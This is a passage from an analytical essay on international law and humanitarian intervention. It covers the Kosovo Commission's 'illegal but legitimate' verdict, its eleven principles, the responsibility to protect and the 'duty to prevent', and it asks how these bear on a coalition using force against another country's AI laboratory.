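Franck used the case as a model for Kosovo. The court did not make it legal to kill and eat a cabin boy, but it did not treat the two men as ordinary murderers. States could likewise agree that NATO broke the Charter, then reduce the consequences almost to nothing because of what it was trying to prevent. The ban would remain, and a government that broke it would have to explain itself. Franck worried that law read too literally can become absurd, and the chapter opens with a remark by A. W. Brian Simpson, a historian of the case, that a law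 forbidding what was necessary "would seem an ass".

Franck's argument is weakest in its reliance on a jury. *Power v. Truth*, a critique of Franck, objects that letting a "jurying process" legitimate violations of the UN Charter would subvert the Charter's limits on force. International law has no independent jury to decide how severe the consequences should be. States and UN bodies judge instead, and some of them are parties to the case, as NATO's members on the Security Council were in March 1999. Because permanent members can veto their own punishment, a system of mitigation may be lenient mainly to powerful states.

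Franck could answer that powerful states escape punishment under any theory, and that under his they would at least have to plead for leniency before a wider audience. The General Assembly would be a fairer jury than the Security Council because no state has a veto there. But governments might come to count on leniency, and a penalty they expect to be nominal would do little to deter them.

### Justification, excuse and necessity

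Criminal lawyers call an act justified if it was not wrong in the circumstances, such as killing an attacker in self-defence. An act is excused if it was wrong but the person does not deserve the usual blame, as when someone commits a crime under threat of death. Mitigation, which the *Mignonette* survivors received, is weaker than either because it reduces only the penalty, while the act is still considered wrong and the person is still blamed.

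The distinction affects whether a country under attack may lawfully fight back. Yugoslavia had no right to fire at NATO's aircraft if NATO had a legal justification, but if NATO had only an excuse or a claim to leniency, Yugoslavia kept its right of self-defence and Russia could lawfully have helped. Similarly, a coalition that called its strike on a country's AI laboratory "illegal but legitimate" would be conceding that the country could lawfully shoot back and that its allies could join in.

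Moral justification is separate from legality, though people often confuse them. Franck's chapter calls some uses of force "illegal but justifiable", although he argues only for mitigation in law. The Foreign Affairs Committee of Britain's House of Commons considered law and morality separately in its 2000 report. The government had told the committee that the war was legal, while lawyers including Ian Brownlie, who had represented Yugoslavia at the International Court, submitted opinions that it was not. The committee found the campaign "of dubious legality in the current state of international law" but "justified on moral grounds", some months before the Commission published its similar verdict.

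The nearest thing to an excuse in international law is the plea of necessity. Belgium added it to its other arguments in 1999 without making clear whether it was meant to stand alone. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out the conditions in its 2001 articles on state responsibility. A state may break an obligation if this is the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril. It must not seriously damage an essential interest of the states to which it owes the obligation, or of the international community as a whole, and it cannot use the plea if it helped to cause the situation. If the plea succeeds, the act is not wrongful, but the state may still have to pay compensation.

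The plea of necessity would appeal to an AI coalition because it covers dangers to the coalition's own people and doesn't require anyone to have committed an atrocity, but the peril would be hard to prove. In 1997 the International Court of Justice rejected Hungary's argument that fear of ecological damage justified abandoning its part of a dam project on the Danube. The Court accepted that a distant peril could count as imminent, but only if it was certain and inevitable. Fear of a merely possible peril was not enough. The case for bombing a laboratory would usually rest on a probability of catastrophe, and even a frightening probability would fail that test. The coalition would also have to show that no other measure, such as an embargo or negotiation, could have worked.

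Even a proven peril would probably not be enough to support a plea of necessity. Under the 2001 articles, necessity cannot excuse the breach of a peremptory norm, and the ban on aggression is the standard example. Another reason to exclude the plea is that the Charter already sets out when states may use force in an emergency, and its limits would mean little if a government that failed to meet them could plead necessity instead.

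Some lawyers doubt that every illegal use of force amounts to aggression, so the bar on aggression might not cover a very limited strike. The International Law Commission's own commentary also says that its article on necessity does not settle the legality of humanitarian intervention. Belgium tried to avoid the problem by arguing that NATO was itself defending peremptory norms. Franchini and Tzanakopoulos answer that a norm can be peremptory without permitting other states to go to war to enforce it. The ban on torture, for example, is peremptory, but nobody thinks that other states may invade every country whose police torture prisoners.

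### A new rule or a tolerated breach

Governments that think Kosovo was right can try to write an exception into the law, or they can keep the ban and forgive the occasional breach. Charney, who thought the campaign's legality questionable at best, hoped it would lead to a new rule letting regional organizations stop atrocities without the Council's approval. A written rule would let states argue about the conditions before a crisis and hold the attackers to them afterwards. But any state that claimed to meet the conditions could also use it. If the law allowed strikes on AI projects that threatened a global catastrophe, the United States could invoke it against a laboratory in Shanghai, and China could invoke it against one in California. Cassese admitted that his own conditions could not exclude abuse. He also warned of an "extremely dangerous armed conflict" if a permanent member felt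 sufficiently offended, and the United States and China are both permanent members with nuclear weapons.

Tolerating rare breaches avoids giving anyone a legal right to use force, and it may well be the safer choice for humanitarian intervention. The drawback is that nobody knows beforehand which breaches other states will forgive. That uncertainty may stop a cautious government from acting when it should, but it does little to deter a reckless one with a Security Council veto.

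A coalition using this approach to stop dangerous AI projects would much rather deter them than bomb them, so it would have to announce its limits in advance and say what it would do to anyone who crossed them. The announcement would itself break the UN Charter's ban on threats of force, and it would turn the exception into the kind of general policy that Simma thought would destroy the law.

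## The Commission's verdict of 2000 and its eleven principles

The Commission judged NATO's 1999 campaign illegal but legitimate. It also proposed changing the law so that states could lawfully intervene in future if they followed certain rules.

Sweden's prime minister, Göran Persson, launched the Independent International Commission on Kosovo in August 1999, two months after the bombing ended, with Kofi Annan's support. The co-chairs were Richard Goldstone, a South African judge and former chief prosecutor of the UN war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, and Carl Tham, a former Swedish education minister. The eleven other members included the American international lawyer Richard Falk, the Canadian writer Michael Ignatieff, the Palestinian politician Hanan Ashrawi and the Russian diplomat Oleg Grinevsky. The commission's task was to examine the origins of the war, the diplomacy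 before it and NATO's decision to fight, and to say whether existing norms and institutions could cope with a similar crisis. It also had a team from the American Bar Association's law programme for Central and Eastern Europe compile data on abuses before, during and after the bombing.

The Commission was neither a court nor a UN body, and its findings were not binding. Seven of the eleven ordinary members came from NATO countries, and none of the thirteen people on the panel came from Serbia or Kosovo. *The Kosovo Report* describes them as citizens of "many non-European, non-Western societies", but "many" overstates the number, since there was one member each from South Africa, Benin, Japan and the Palestinian territories. The membership is a reason to check the reasoning carefully, though the report criticizes NATO too severely to be called a whitewash.

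### Why illegal, and why legitimate

The Commission needed little argument to find the campaign illegal, since the Security Council had not approved it. It did not accept Belgium's theory that the Council had implicitly authorized the campaign. It also observed that the diplomacy had broken the Charter before the bombing began, because governments negotiated with Milošević largely by threatening him with force.

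The Commission argued that the campaign was legitimate because diplomacy had been exhausted, a humanitarian catastrophe threatened, and the war freed Kosovo's Albanian majority from a long period of oppression. These are reasons to think the campaign was morally justified, whether or not other governments accepted it.

The claim about diplomacy is hard to reconcile with the Commission's own history of the crisis. The Commission found that the best chance for a settlement came before 1998, when governments had plenty of warning but did little. They gave too little support to Kosovo's non-violent movement and left the province out of the 1995 Dayton negotiations, which ended the war in Bosnia. Many Kosovo Albanians concluded that only violence would attract attention. When the major powers did take the crisis seriously, they sent both sides mixed signals. The Commission nonetheless thought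 it impossible to say that better diplomacy would have worked, because the minimum demands of Belgrade and the Kosovo Albanians were incompatible.

Diplomacy may well have been exhausted by March 1999, but the governments that then went to war were partly responsible. That can defeat a legal plea of necessity, but it matters less morally, because people in danger don't lose their claim to help when the helpers were negligent earlier. Still, it suggests that a government that ignores a problem for eight years should be cautious about calling force its last resort.

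The Commission also noted that threats had narrowed the allies' choices. Negotiators believed that Milošević responded only to coercion, and a threat stays credible only if the government making it is prepared to carry it out. By March, doing nothing would have damaged NATO's reputation, which put pressure on the allies to act for a reason unrelated to protecting Kosovo's civilians.

The Commission used "illegal but legitimate" to describe a fault, the gap between legality and legitimacy, and thought it unhealthy to leave that gap open. While the gap exists, a government that expects a massacre but faces a veto has to choose between obeying the law and helping the victims. If it obeys, the law protects the killers, but if it intervenes, other governments learn that a powerful state can break the law when it feels strongly enough.

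### The eleven principles

The Commission had a model in the five criteria for legitimate humanitarian intervention that the Danish Institute of International Affairs had suggested: serious violations of human rights or humanitarian law, a failure by the Council to act, action by several states, only necessary and proportionate force, and "disinterestedness" among the intervening states. The Institute itself disliked any basis for force outside existing law.

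The Commission's list is longer and has two levels. An intervention must satisfy all three threshold principles to have any claim to legitimacy. The eight contextual principles then raise or lower the legitimacy of an intervention that has passed. Governments can use the list beforehand to decide whether to fight, and anyone can use it afterwards to judge them. Numbered straight through, with the threshold principles first, the list runs as follows:

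1. A government is violating human rights or humanitarian law severely and over a sustained period, or the state has collapsed and left its people exposed to great suffering and risk.
2. The overriding aim, from the first threat to the end of the operation, is to protect the victims directly.
3. The interveners choose a method that they can reasonably expect to end the catastrophe as fast as possible. They take steps to protect all civilians, limit the damage to civilian society and do not punish the target government or retaliate against it.
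4. There has been a serious attempt at a peaceful solution, one that would end the abuse reliably or restore adequate government.
5. The lack of Council authorization does not settle the matter if a veto has blocked it, or if states reasonably expected a veto and could not practically appeal to the General Assembly.
6. Milder measures such as mediation, observers, sanctions and embargoes have failed, and further delay would make a catastrophe significantly more likely.
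7. The intervention is not the project of one state. Several states have authorized it through a joint process, and several take part.
8. No principal organ of the UN has formally censured or condemned it.
9. The interveners obey the laws of war even more strictly than in an ordinary war, including during any occupation afterwards.
10. They do not justify the intervention by territorial or economic goals, and they are credibly willing to withdraw their troops and end economic pressure as soon as the humanitarian aims allow.
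11. Once the fighting has achieved its aims, they commit enough resources to sustain the population and rebuild the society quickly, and do not keep up long punitive sanctions.

The principles apply to interventions by the UN as well as by coalitions, so even the Council's permission does not guarantee legitimacy. The Commission did not weight the contextual principles, so two fair-minded people could agree that an intervention satisfied five of them and failed three, and still disagree about whether it was legitimate.

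### Vetoes, allies, censure and motives

Principle 5 covers both a coalition whose request to the Security Council was vetoed and one that never asked because it expected a veto. The Commission's wording seems to apply the condition about the General Assembly only to the coalition that never asked. On that reading, states whose request was vetoed could go to war without first trying the Assembly. It is hard to see why the Commission would want this, since the Assembly can open an emergency session within a day.

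The Commission says that when states act on an expected veto, the veto in effect gives way to a finding by a large majority of "a coalition of the willing" that a catastrophe is present or imminent. But a coalition of the willing contains only the states that chose to join it, so almost any coalition could produce such a majority. If the Commission had meant a large majority of all UN members, the condition would be demanding, and the natural place to test it would be the Assembly, which principle 5 lets the coalition avoid. The principle also applies whether or not the veto was reasonable, so a permanent member that blocks a war because the evidence is poor is treated the same as one that is shielding a friendly government.

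Principle 7 requires other governments to share in the decision through some multilateral process, and some of them to take part in the operation. NATO met this requirement easily, since its members decide by consensus and many of them supplied forces. The principle's weakness is that it requires only "some established collective support", without specifying how many states are enough or whether they must come from more than one bloc. Cassese's conditions were stricter because they included the attitude of most UN members. Under the Commission's version, a dominant power with a few dependent allies could claim to have met the requirement.

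Principle 8 favours the permanent members. They can veto censure by the Security Council and stay outside the International Court's jurisdiction, and the Commission named these two as the organs whose censure would matter most. However, the General Assembly is also a principal organ and no state can veto its resolutions, so a permanent member could realistically fail the test there. The principle is also more useful for judging an attack afterwards than for planning one, since a UN body will rarely condemn an attack before it happens.

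Principle 10 is narrower than the Danish Institute's "disinterestedness". It excludes territorial and economic goals as justifications, but it does not require the intervening states to have no interests at stake. NATO's members wanted to keep the Balkans stable and preserve the alliance's credibility, and the principle permits such motives as long as protecting the victims remains the overriding aim under principle 2. This seems sensible, because a government with no interest in a country will seldom risk its soldiers there. Outsiders cannot observe motives, but they can observe whether the troops leave and the economic pressure stops, so the demand for prompt withdrawal may be the more valuable half of the principle. That demand would be awkward for any AI coalition whose members had companies competing with the target.

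### NATO's record against the list

The Commission published its principles after the war, but said they could be used to judge past interventions. Its own findings cast doubt on whether NATO met several of them, including two of the three that every legitimate intervention must meet.

Principle 3 is the hardest one for the campaign to meet. NATO believed that a fairly short bombing campaign would make Milošević sign the Rambouillet agreement, which *The Kosovo Report* calls "a major mistake". The alliance also underestimated the "obvious risk", as the report puts it, that Serbian forces would turn on the Kosovo Albanians. If the risk was obvious, it is difficult to argue that bombing from the air, with no army ready to enter Kosovo, was reasonably calculated to end the catastrophe as rapidly as possible. The Commission found that Belgrade had organized the expulsions systematically, and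 that the bombing did not provoke them but "created an environment" that made them feasible. Governments had not warned the UN's refugee agency to expect a mass flight.

Principle 2 requires direct protection of the victims, whereas NATO tried to protect them indirectly, by bombing Yugoslavia until its government gave in. Such coercion can be the only practical way to help people on the ground, but in Kosovo it left the victims without any protection for eleven weeks while NATO widened its targets to include Serbia's infrastructure.

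The trigger in principle 1 is easier to defend, though it was less clear in March 1999 than it looks now. The report calls casualties before the bombing "relatively low", and most of the people displaced inside Kosovo had gone home after the October agreement. But NATO could point to a decade of repression, more than 400,000 people driven from their homes at some point in the previous year, and renewed violence since December. That probably amounts to severe and sustained violations. The mass expulsions came later, so they cannot help satisfy this principle.

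The Commission found that NATO had made less than a maximal effort to go through the UN, but partly excused this because a two-thirds majority in the General Assembly was unlikely. That excuse conflicts with the purpose of asking, which is to find out whether other states accept the case. A coalition can reasonably call an appeal to the Assembly impractical if there is no time or if the session would give the target a chance to prepare. But if it stays away because it expects to lose, it has good evidence that many states do not accept its case. The defeat of the Russian draft in the Council helps NATO with principle 8, but does not make up for the failure to ask the Assembly.

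The Commission also had concerns about how NATO conducted the bombing. It accepted the tribunal prosecutors' view that the evidence gave no basis for charging individuals, but it thought some of NATO's practices were open to the allegation that they broke the laws of war. It criticized the use of cluster bombs and of shells and missiles tipped with depleted uranium, the toxic leaks from bombed factories and refineries, and the attack on Serbian television. It wanted stricter standards for anyone who claims to use force for humanitarian reasons, and proposed making them mandatory through a new "Protocol III", an addition to the treaties on the laws of war.

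The Commission judged the campaign legitimate despite this record. It wrote that applying the framework to Kosovo was meant "to structure debate rather than to resolve controversy", and that it expected reasonable disagreement. This is candid, but it makes the threshold principles look less strict than their name suggests. If a war fought by a method with obvious risks can fail to prevent the catastrophe and still count as legitimate, the threshold does not exclude much.

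### What NATO knew and what happened later

It is not clear whether the Commission was judging the decision of March 1999 or its results. Governments could assess the failure of talks and the threat of catastrophe before the bombing, but the liberation of Kosovo's Albanians was a result. The summary of *The Kosovo Report* gives exhausted diplomacy and the liberation as justification, but not the threatened catastrophe.

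The result was an attractive basis for the verdict because NATO had failed in its avowed aim of preventing massive ethnic cleansing. If the Commission had relied on that aim alone, it would have had to explain away a huge expulsion that took place while NATO aircraft were overhead. The war had unquestionably achieved the departure of the Yugoslav army and police, which ended the systematic oppression of the majority. The Commission wrote that the war was "neither a success nor a failure; it was in fact both".

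But governments must decide before they know the results. Had Milošević held out until the alliance gave up, with the refugees still in camps, the same decision on the same evidence would have looked indefensible. It is fairer to judge the decision by what NATO could reasonably expect. It could expect some form of liberation, because it was far stronger than Yugoslavia and the agreement it wanted signed would have given Kosovo self-government under NATO's protection. It misjudged how much Kosovo's civilians would suffer before then. On the evidence of March 1999, the decision to act forcefully is easier to defend than the method.

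A war's results also keep changing. The report lists Milošević's survival in power and worse repression inside Serbia among the war's failures. He lost power in October 2000, at about the time the report appeared.

Liberation also calls for caution as a justification because many millions of people live under oppressive governments, far more than face an imminent massacre. Principle 1 refers to severe violations and principle 2 to protection, but neither mentions freedom from a hated regime. A later coalition could therefore claim much more by relying on the verdict than by relying on the principles.

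### The plan to close the gap

The Commission wanted reform in three steps. States would first use the framework as an informal guide for arguing about particular crises. The General Assembly would then adopt some version of it as a declaration. Finally, UN members would adapt the Charter to match, by formal amendment if they could.

The proposed amendments were short. Article 1, on the UN's purposes, would mention respect for human rights alongside peace and security. Article 24 would make the Council responsible for "fundamental human rights" as well as for peace. The word "fundamental" would limit this responsibility to serious violations and leave the rest to the General Assembly. Article 39, on threats to the peace, would gain the phrase "serious violation of human rights". The Council could then respond to atrocities inside one country without stretching the meaning of "threat to the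 peace", and would find it harder to do nothing.

None of this would have helped in 1999, because Russia could still have used its veto under the amended text. The Commission said that UN members must adjust the veto "in a judicious manner" for extreme humanitarian crises, and it wanted a larger Council, but it offered no wording for a change to the veto. All five permanent members must ratify any Charter amendment, so each of the states with the most to lose could block it. The Commission knew that resistance would be strong and suggested milder alternatives, such as Assembly declarations interpreting the existing Charter. UN members have since adopted neither its framework nor its amendments.

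Some critics thought the framework was unnecessary, because lawyers could read the ban on force loosely enough to make legitimate interventions legal. Participants at the Commission's seminar in Johannesburg worried instead that published principles would give powerful states more discretion to use force and weaken both the law and the UN. Some governments that were willing to intervene also objected, because a list of triggers might turn into a duty and they preferred to choose when and where to respond.

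The Johannesburg worry is the hardest to answer, and the Commission partly shared it. It warned about the precedent Kosovo had set, and noted that NATO's claim of a right to bypass the Council made other parts of the world feel vulnerable. It insisted that future action should involve the Council's consideration and decision. It replied to critics that governments would keep intervening with or without written principles, and that a shared list at least forces them to address the points that hurt their case. That seems right, but principles 5 and 7 are so vague that a government with bad motives could easily quote the list.

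### Double standards

Nelson Mandela, South Africa's former president, spoke at the Johannesburg seminar in August 2000. He admired Annan's plea for UN intervention against gross human rights violations but noted that few states had endorsed it. He found their reluctance understandable, given a wariness of "intervention too readily initiated". He and other critics from outside the West also objected to double standards in choosing which crises to act on.

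The complaint has two versions. One is that Western states intervene too easily, and that humanitarian language lets them do to weaker countries what nobody could do to them. *The Kosovo Report* traces this suspicion to colonialism and the Cold War, and acknowledges that many countries are more strongly committed to sovereignty than the West is. The other version is that Western states intervene too seldom, and mostly for Europeans. The Commission conceded that the world had given catastrophes elsewhere, including the genocide in Rwanda, less priority than Kosovo. It also found that camps for Kosovo's refugees offered better conditions than refugees in Africa generally received, at a time when aid budgets worldwide were shrinking.

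Selectivity does not by itself make a particular intervention wrong. A lifeguard who saves one swimmer and neglects another has still done right by the first. But selectivity is evidence about motives, and it strongly affects whether governments accept a rule. Those that expect the rule to apply only to them and never to the powerful have little reason to support it, however good the case for a particular intervention. The Commission believed that states were generally too reluctant to intervene, "eager to find excuses", and that too much intervention was the smaller danger. People in countries that might become targets could reasonably consider it the greater one.

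### Kosovo since the verdict

The Commission said that what later became of Kosovo would shape the judgment on the war. In the first year there was a new wave of ethnic cleansing, this time mainly against Serbs, while some 40,000 foreign troops were in the province. The Commission called the failure to stop it a major failure of the international community. More than half of Kosovo's Serbs left, and many of the rest lived in enclaves or in the divided city of Mitrovica. Kosovo's minorities received neither the protection that principle 3 requires interveners to give all civilians nor the recovery that principle 11 requires for the whole population.

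The Commission recommended "conditional independence" for Kosovo. Kosovo would govern itself outside Yugoslavia, foreign powers would guarantee its security and oversee the protection of minorities, and Serbia could not veto the arrangement by refusing to negotiate. Something close to this happened. Kosovo declared independence in February 2008 and remained under foreign supervision until 2012. In 2010 the International Court of Justice advised that the declaration had not violated international law. More than a hundred states have recognized Kosovo, but Serbia, Russia and China have not. The journalist Tela writes in *Je li Srbija bolje razumjela Washington od Kosova?* that relations between Serbia and Kosovo are further from normal than ever, six years after both signed an agreement in Washington.

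Most Kosovo Albanians wanted independence, and it secured the liberation on which the Commission's verdict partly rests. It also bore out the Yugoslav representative's complaint in 1999 that his country would lose territory either way. No NATO member took any land, so the intervention kept to the wording of principle 10. But the target state lost a province, even though a Council resolution had reaffirmed its territorial integrity, and other governments will have noticed.

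Some of the troops are still in Kosovo, but the case for calling this a breach of principle 10 is weak, since some of the pressure for them to stay comes from Kosovo's Serbs. Radio Evropa e Lirë's *Shefi i KFOR-it* describes a meeting between the commander of NATO's force and the leader of the main Kosovo Serb party, which objects to NATO gradually reducing its presence at the bridge in Mitrovica.

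The Commission had also warned that the war greatly strengthened the Kosovo Albanian politicians who had advocated violence. Hashim Thaçi, a political leader of the KLA, was prime minister when Kosovo declared independence and later became its president. On 16 September 2026, a Kosovo court in The Hague with international judges convicted him and three other former KLA leaders of war crimes. According to the Kosovo Specialist Chambers' *Hashim Thaçi and co-defendants found guilty of war crimes* (2026), the four were responsible for 96 murders, the torture of 303 people and the arbitrary detention of 385. Their victims included Serbs and Roma, but also Kosovo Albanians linked to rival political or military groups. Thaçi and Jakup Krasniqi each received 25 years in prison, Kadri Veseli 18 and Rexhep Selimi 13.

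The judges acquitted all four of crimes against humanity because the prosecutor had not proved a widespread or systematic attack on civilians. The presiding judge also stressed that the trial concerned neither the legitimacy of the KLA and its goal of independence nor the crimes that Serbian forces had undoubtedly committed against Kosovo Albanians. The convictions therefore bear on how well NATO and the UN protected people afterwards, but they don't show that NATO was wrong to intervene. Abrahams (2026) writes in *Kosovo's Justice Gap* that the foreign governments and international forces in Kosovo at the time "largely watched" as such crimes took place. An assessment that credits the war with the freedom of the majority also has to count the treatment of these victims against it.

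The judgment is not final. *Krerët e UÇK-së dërgojnë njoftimin për Apel* (Xhemajliu, 2026) reports that all four men had given notice of appeal by 30 November and that the prosecution would appeal too.

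## The responsibility to protect, 2001 to 2011

Most of the world's governments rejected humanitarian intervention in April 2000, six months before the Commission proposed making it lawful. They did so in Havana, at the first summit of the Group of 77. The group had 133 members, according to *G-77 Summit Stresses South-South Cooperation* (Grogg and Acosta, 2000), enough for a two-thirds majority in the General Assembly if they all voted together. In the *Declaration of the South Summit* (Group of 77, 2000), heads of state and government repeated their foreign ministers' rejection from the previous September and said that a right of humanitarian intervention had no legal basis in the UN Charter.

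The leaders also expressed deep concern about the 1998 attack on the El-Shifa pharmaceutical factory in Sudan, which the United States had bombed on suspicion that it made chemical weapons. They rejected unilateral sanctions against developing countries. A coalition that bombed an AI laboratory in a developing country could therefore expect little sympathy from this bloc, and might get little support for an embargo either.

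Kofi Annan had asked the General Assembly how governments should respond to "a Rwanda, to a Srebrenica" if humanitarian intervention was an unacceptable assault on sovereignty. The Havana declaration did not answer his question. Canada's government set up a panel to look for an answer that both sides could accept.

### From a right to a responsibility

The panel was the International Commission on Intervention and State Sovereignty (ICISS). Its co-chairs were Gareth Evans, a former Australian foreign minister, and Mohamed Sahnoun, an Algerian diplomat. Michael Ignatieff, one of the ten other members, had served on the Kosovo Commission. The commission consulted more than 200 people in twelve cities, including Beijing, Cairo and New Delhi, and agreed unanimously on its report, *The Responsibility to Protect* (2001).

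ICISS wanted governments to stop arguing about a "right to intervene". It thought the phrase focused on the claims of the intervening states instead of the needs of the victims, and made anyone who objected sound opposed to humanitarianism. It proposed a "responsibility to protect", which belongs first to each state and passes to other states if that state is unwilling or unable to protect its people. The responsibility includes preventing atrocities, reacting to them and rebuilding afterwards. A government that accepts this idea does not have to choose between sovereignty and human rights, because protecting its population is part of sovereignty.

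The new language made the idea easier to accept but didn't settle when force was justified. ICISS set six criteria for deciding that: just cause, right intention, last resort, proportional means, reasonable prospects and right authority.

Just cause requires large-scale loss of life or large-scale ethnic cleansing, either happening or imminently likely. ICISS included deaths that were not deliberate, such as those caused by state neglect or by natural or environmental disasters that a government could not or would not deal with. It excluded political repression, racial discrimination and military coups, which might justify sanctions but not military intervention. The Kosovo Commission had judged the 1999 war legitimate partly because it liberated Kosovo's Albanians from an oppressive government. By the ICISS standard, that would not have been a sufficient reason for war.

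ICISS would let governments act before large-scale killing began if they had "clear evidence" that it was likely. It could not find an ideal judge of such evidence. The International Committee of the Red Cross was an obvious candidate but was unwilling, because it has to stay out of political decisions. ICISS settled for reports by UN agencies and other credible organizations, and for fact-finding missions sent by the Council or the Secretary-General.

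Right intention means that the main purpose of an intervention is to halt or avert suffering, though governments may have other motives too. ICISS did not accept overthrowing a government as a legitimate aim in itself, but it conceded that disabling a regime's capacity to harm its people might be essential. In practice it can be very hard to disable that capacity without overthrowing the regime.

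Force is a last resort if governments have reasonable grounds for thinking that the alternatives would fail, even if they have not tried them all. Proportional means are the minimum force needed to protect people. Reasonable prospects require that force have a fair chance of success and be unlikely to lead to a worse outcome than doing nothing.

ICISS concluded that the test of reasonable prospects would probably rule out military action against any permanent member of the Security Council or other major power, even if every other condition were met, because the danger of a larger war would be too great. It acknowledged the double standard but argued that this was no reason to rule out intervention elsewhere. The same test would almost always rule out attacks on AI projects in the United States or China. A government convinced that a project would kill everyone could reply that even a major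 war was the lesser harm, but it would have to be very sure that the danger was real and that force would remove it.

In the foreword, ICISS also explained that it designed the framework for states protecting people in other countries, and warned against applying it to states defending their own nationals. A coalition enforcing limits on AI would mostly be defending its own members' nationals.

### When the Council fails to act

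Right authority was the hardest criterion. ICISS said that states must always ask the Security Council before intervening, which NATO had not done in Kosovo. It wanted the permanent members to agree not to veto protection missions that had majority support, unless their vital national interests were involved. Under that exception, the United States and China would face no pressure to abstain on a resolution against their own AI developers.

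If the Council refused or took too long, governments could go to an emergency session of the General Assembly. ICISS thought that overwhelming support there would give an intervention "a high degree of legitimacy", but doubted that a two-thirds majority could often be found. A regional organization could also act within its own area and seek the Council's approval afterwards, as West African states had done in Liberia and Sierra Leone. The regional route would not have helped NATO, since Yugoslavia was not a member.

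ICISS neither permitted nor ruled out force by coalitions acting without any of these bodies. It judged that governments would never agree on proposals that recognized such interventions as valid. Yet it asked whether bypassing the Council did more harm to international order than letting people be slaughtered while the Council stood by. It warned that if the Council failed to act in a "conscience-shocking" case, some states would probably intervene anyway, and their success could seriously damage the UN's credibility.

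ICISS meant the warning to push the Council into action, but a government that wanted to bypass the Council could also quote it. The commission pointed out, however, that permanent members who insist on keeping their own veto have a weaker case for ignoring someone else's.

### What governments agreed in 2005

Two further UN reports took up the idea in 2004 and 2005. The United Nations' *About the Responsibility to Protect* notes that neither gave any basis for using force for this purpose other than Security Council authorization. World leaders endorsed the responsibility to protect (R2P) at a summit in September 2005. The Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect's *2005 World Summit Outcome A/60/L.1* (2005) reproduces paragraphs 138 and 139, which define R2P and omit much of what ICISS had proposed.

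| Question | ICISS, 2001 | World Summit, 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| Which harms count? | Large-scale loss of life or ethnic cleansing, including deaths from state neglect, state collapse and natural disasters | Genocide, war crimes, ethnic cleansing and crimes against humanity |
| When may other states step in? | When the state is unwilling or unable to stop the harm | When peaceful means are inadequate and national authorities "manifestly fail" to protect people |
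| Who can authorize force? | The Council first, then possibly the General Assembly or a regional organization | The Council, "on a case-by-case basis" |
| What other tests must force meet? | Right intention, last resort, proportional means and reasonable prospects | None listed |
| What about the veto? | Permanent members should restrain its use | No mention |
| What happens after an intervention? | The intervening states help to rebuild | No mention |

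Paragraph 139 uses weaker language for force than for peaceful measures. UN members accept that the international community "has the responsibility" to use diplomatic, humanitarian and other peaceful means, but say only that they are "prepared to take collective action" under Chapter VII. Because they would do so "case-by-case", the Council can act in one crisis and ignore a similar one, and the text imposes no duty to rescue anyone.

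The list of four crimes excludes famines, epidemics and accidents, however many people they kill. But it is wider than the ICISS test in one respect, because it includes some crimes against humanity, such as apartheid, that need not involve mass killing and against which ICISS would not have allowed force.

Ban Ki-moon, Annan's successor, wrote in his 2009 report to the UN General Assembly, *Implementing the responsibility to protect*, that R2P covered only the four crimes until members decided otherwise. Extending it to HIV/AIDS, climate change or natural disasters would "stretch the concept beyond recognition". The same objection would apply to extending it to AI accidents. Whether a dangerous AI project could amount to one of the four crimes is a separate question.

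R2P therefore adds very little authority to use force. The Council can authorize military action inside a country to stop any of the four crimes, but it had already done so in the 1990s. R2P gives no such power to a coalition, to NATO or to the General Assembly, and it leaves the veto as it was. Ban wrote that R2P "does not alter, indeed it reinforces" members' legal obligation not to use force outside the Charter. A campaign like the one in Kosovo would have been just as illegal after 2005 as it was in 1999.

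An intervention without Council approval might also have been harder to present as legitimate after 2005, in the sense of being accepted by other governments. In 1999 NATO could say that governments had never agreed what to do when the Council was blocked, but in 2005 they agreed to act through the Council and provided no fallback. The moral argument for saving people from a massacre was as strong as before, but a coalition that relied on it could no longer claim that governments had never considered the problem. Governments still cited R2P when it suited them, as Russia did over Georgia in 2008.

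African states had gone further among themselves. The African Union's founding treaty, adopted in 2000, gives the Union a right to intervene in a member state in cases of war crimes, genocide or crimes against humanity. Because its members accepted this right in advance, the treaty is a closer model than Kosovo for an AI treaty with enforcement powers. But such a treaty binds only the states that join it.

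### The duty to prevent

In early 2004, before the Summit, the American scholars Lee Feinstein and Anne-Marie Slaughter (2004) proposed in *A Duty to Prevent* that states had a collective duty to stop certain governments from acquiring or using weapons of mass destruction. They called this duty a corollary of the responsibility to protect. They argued that a campaign of executions and a nuclear attack would both be mass murder, so governments that had a responsibility to stop the executions should also have a duty to prevent the nuclear attack.

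The duty would cover governments "without internal checks on their power", and state sponsors of terrorism, if they sought such weapons. It would take effect when existing treaties had failed to stop such a government, when the government had cheated or withdrawn, or when the rules had a gap. Feinstein and Slaughter focused on closed societies because outsiders might discover a danger there too late, and because nobody inside could restrain the ruler. They wanted to shift the burden of proof from the states that suspected a programme to the state under suspicion.

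Most of the measures they proposed were peaceful, such as security guarantees, aid, inspections, targeted sanctions and criminal charges against individual rulers. Force would come last, on the smallest scale that could work, and only with a reasonable chance of success. They preferred Council authorization. If the Council was paralysed, governments should turn to the regional organization most affected, and then to another with broad membership, such as NATO. Governments could consider a coalition of the willing or unilateral action only after trying all of these in good faith.

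Feinstein and Slaughter thus allowed unauthorized force as a last resort, which the Summit refused to do the following year. Slaughter was not entirely consistent. In her essay *The duty to prevent*, she compared an intervening state to the police, who need a warrant before they search a house, and said it should make sure an operation is legal before starting it.

Slaughter and Feinstein also accepted that governments would apply the duty unequally. They limited it to cases where it could do some good, so it would cover North Korea but not China. In a shorter version of *A Duty to Prevent*, they wrote that preventive measures would obviously be easier against a small country than against a major power.

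Evans, who had co-chaired ICISS, attacked the proposal at a conference of international lawyers that April. In *Uneasy Bedfellows*, Evans (2004) objected that the proposal judged governments by what they were instead of what they did. He wanted rules that treated Norway and North Korea alike, because states would not accept rules that applied only to some of them. He also thought the two scholars were too ready to bypass the Council, and that NATO's approval would impress few countries outside the alliance.

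His objection about evidence is the most damaging. He would allow force against a threat that was not yet imminent, but only if the threat was real, and Iraq had shown how badly governments could misjudge that. The United States and its allies invaded in March 2003 to remove weapons that turned out not to exist. Feinstein and Slaughter knew by then that searchers were finding no stockpiles, yet they used Iraq to show why the duty was needed, on the grounds that Saddam Hussein still had the intention and the capacity to build such weapons. They also conceded that the evidence against the factory in Sudan "remains thin". Shifting the burden of proof would make such mistakes more likely, because a government can't easily prove that it has no secret programme.

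Evans suggested that the less imminent the threat and the weaker the evidence, the more multilateral support a coalition needs. This seems sensible for AI too, because a coalition would need the most support when other governments had the most reason to doubt the danger.

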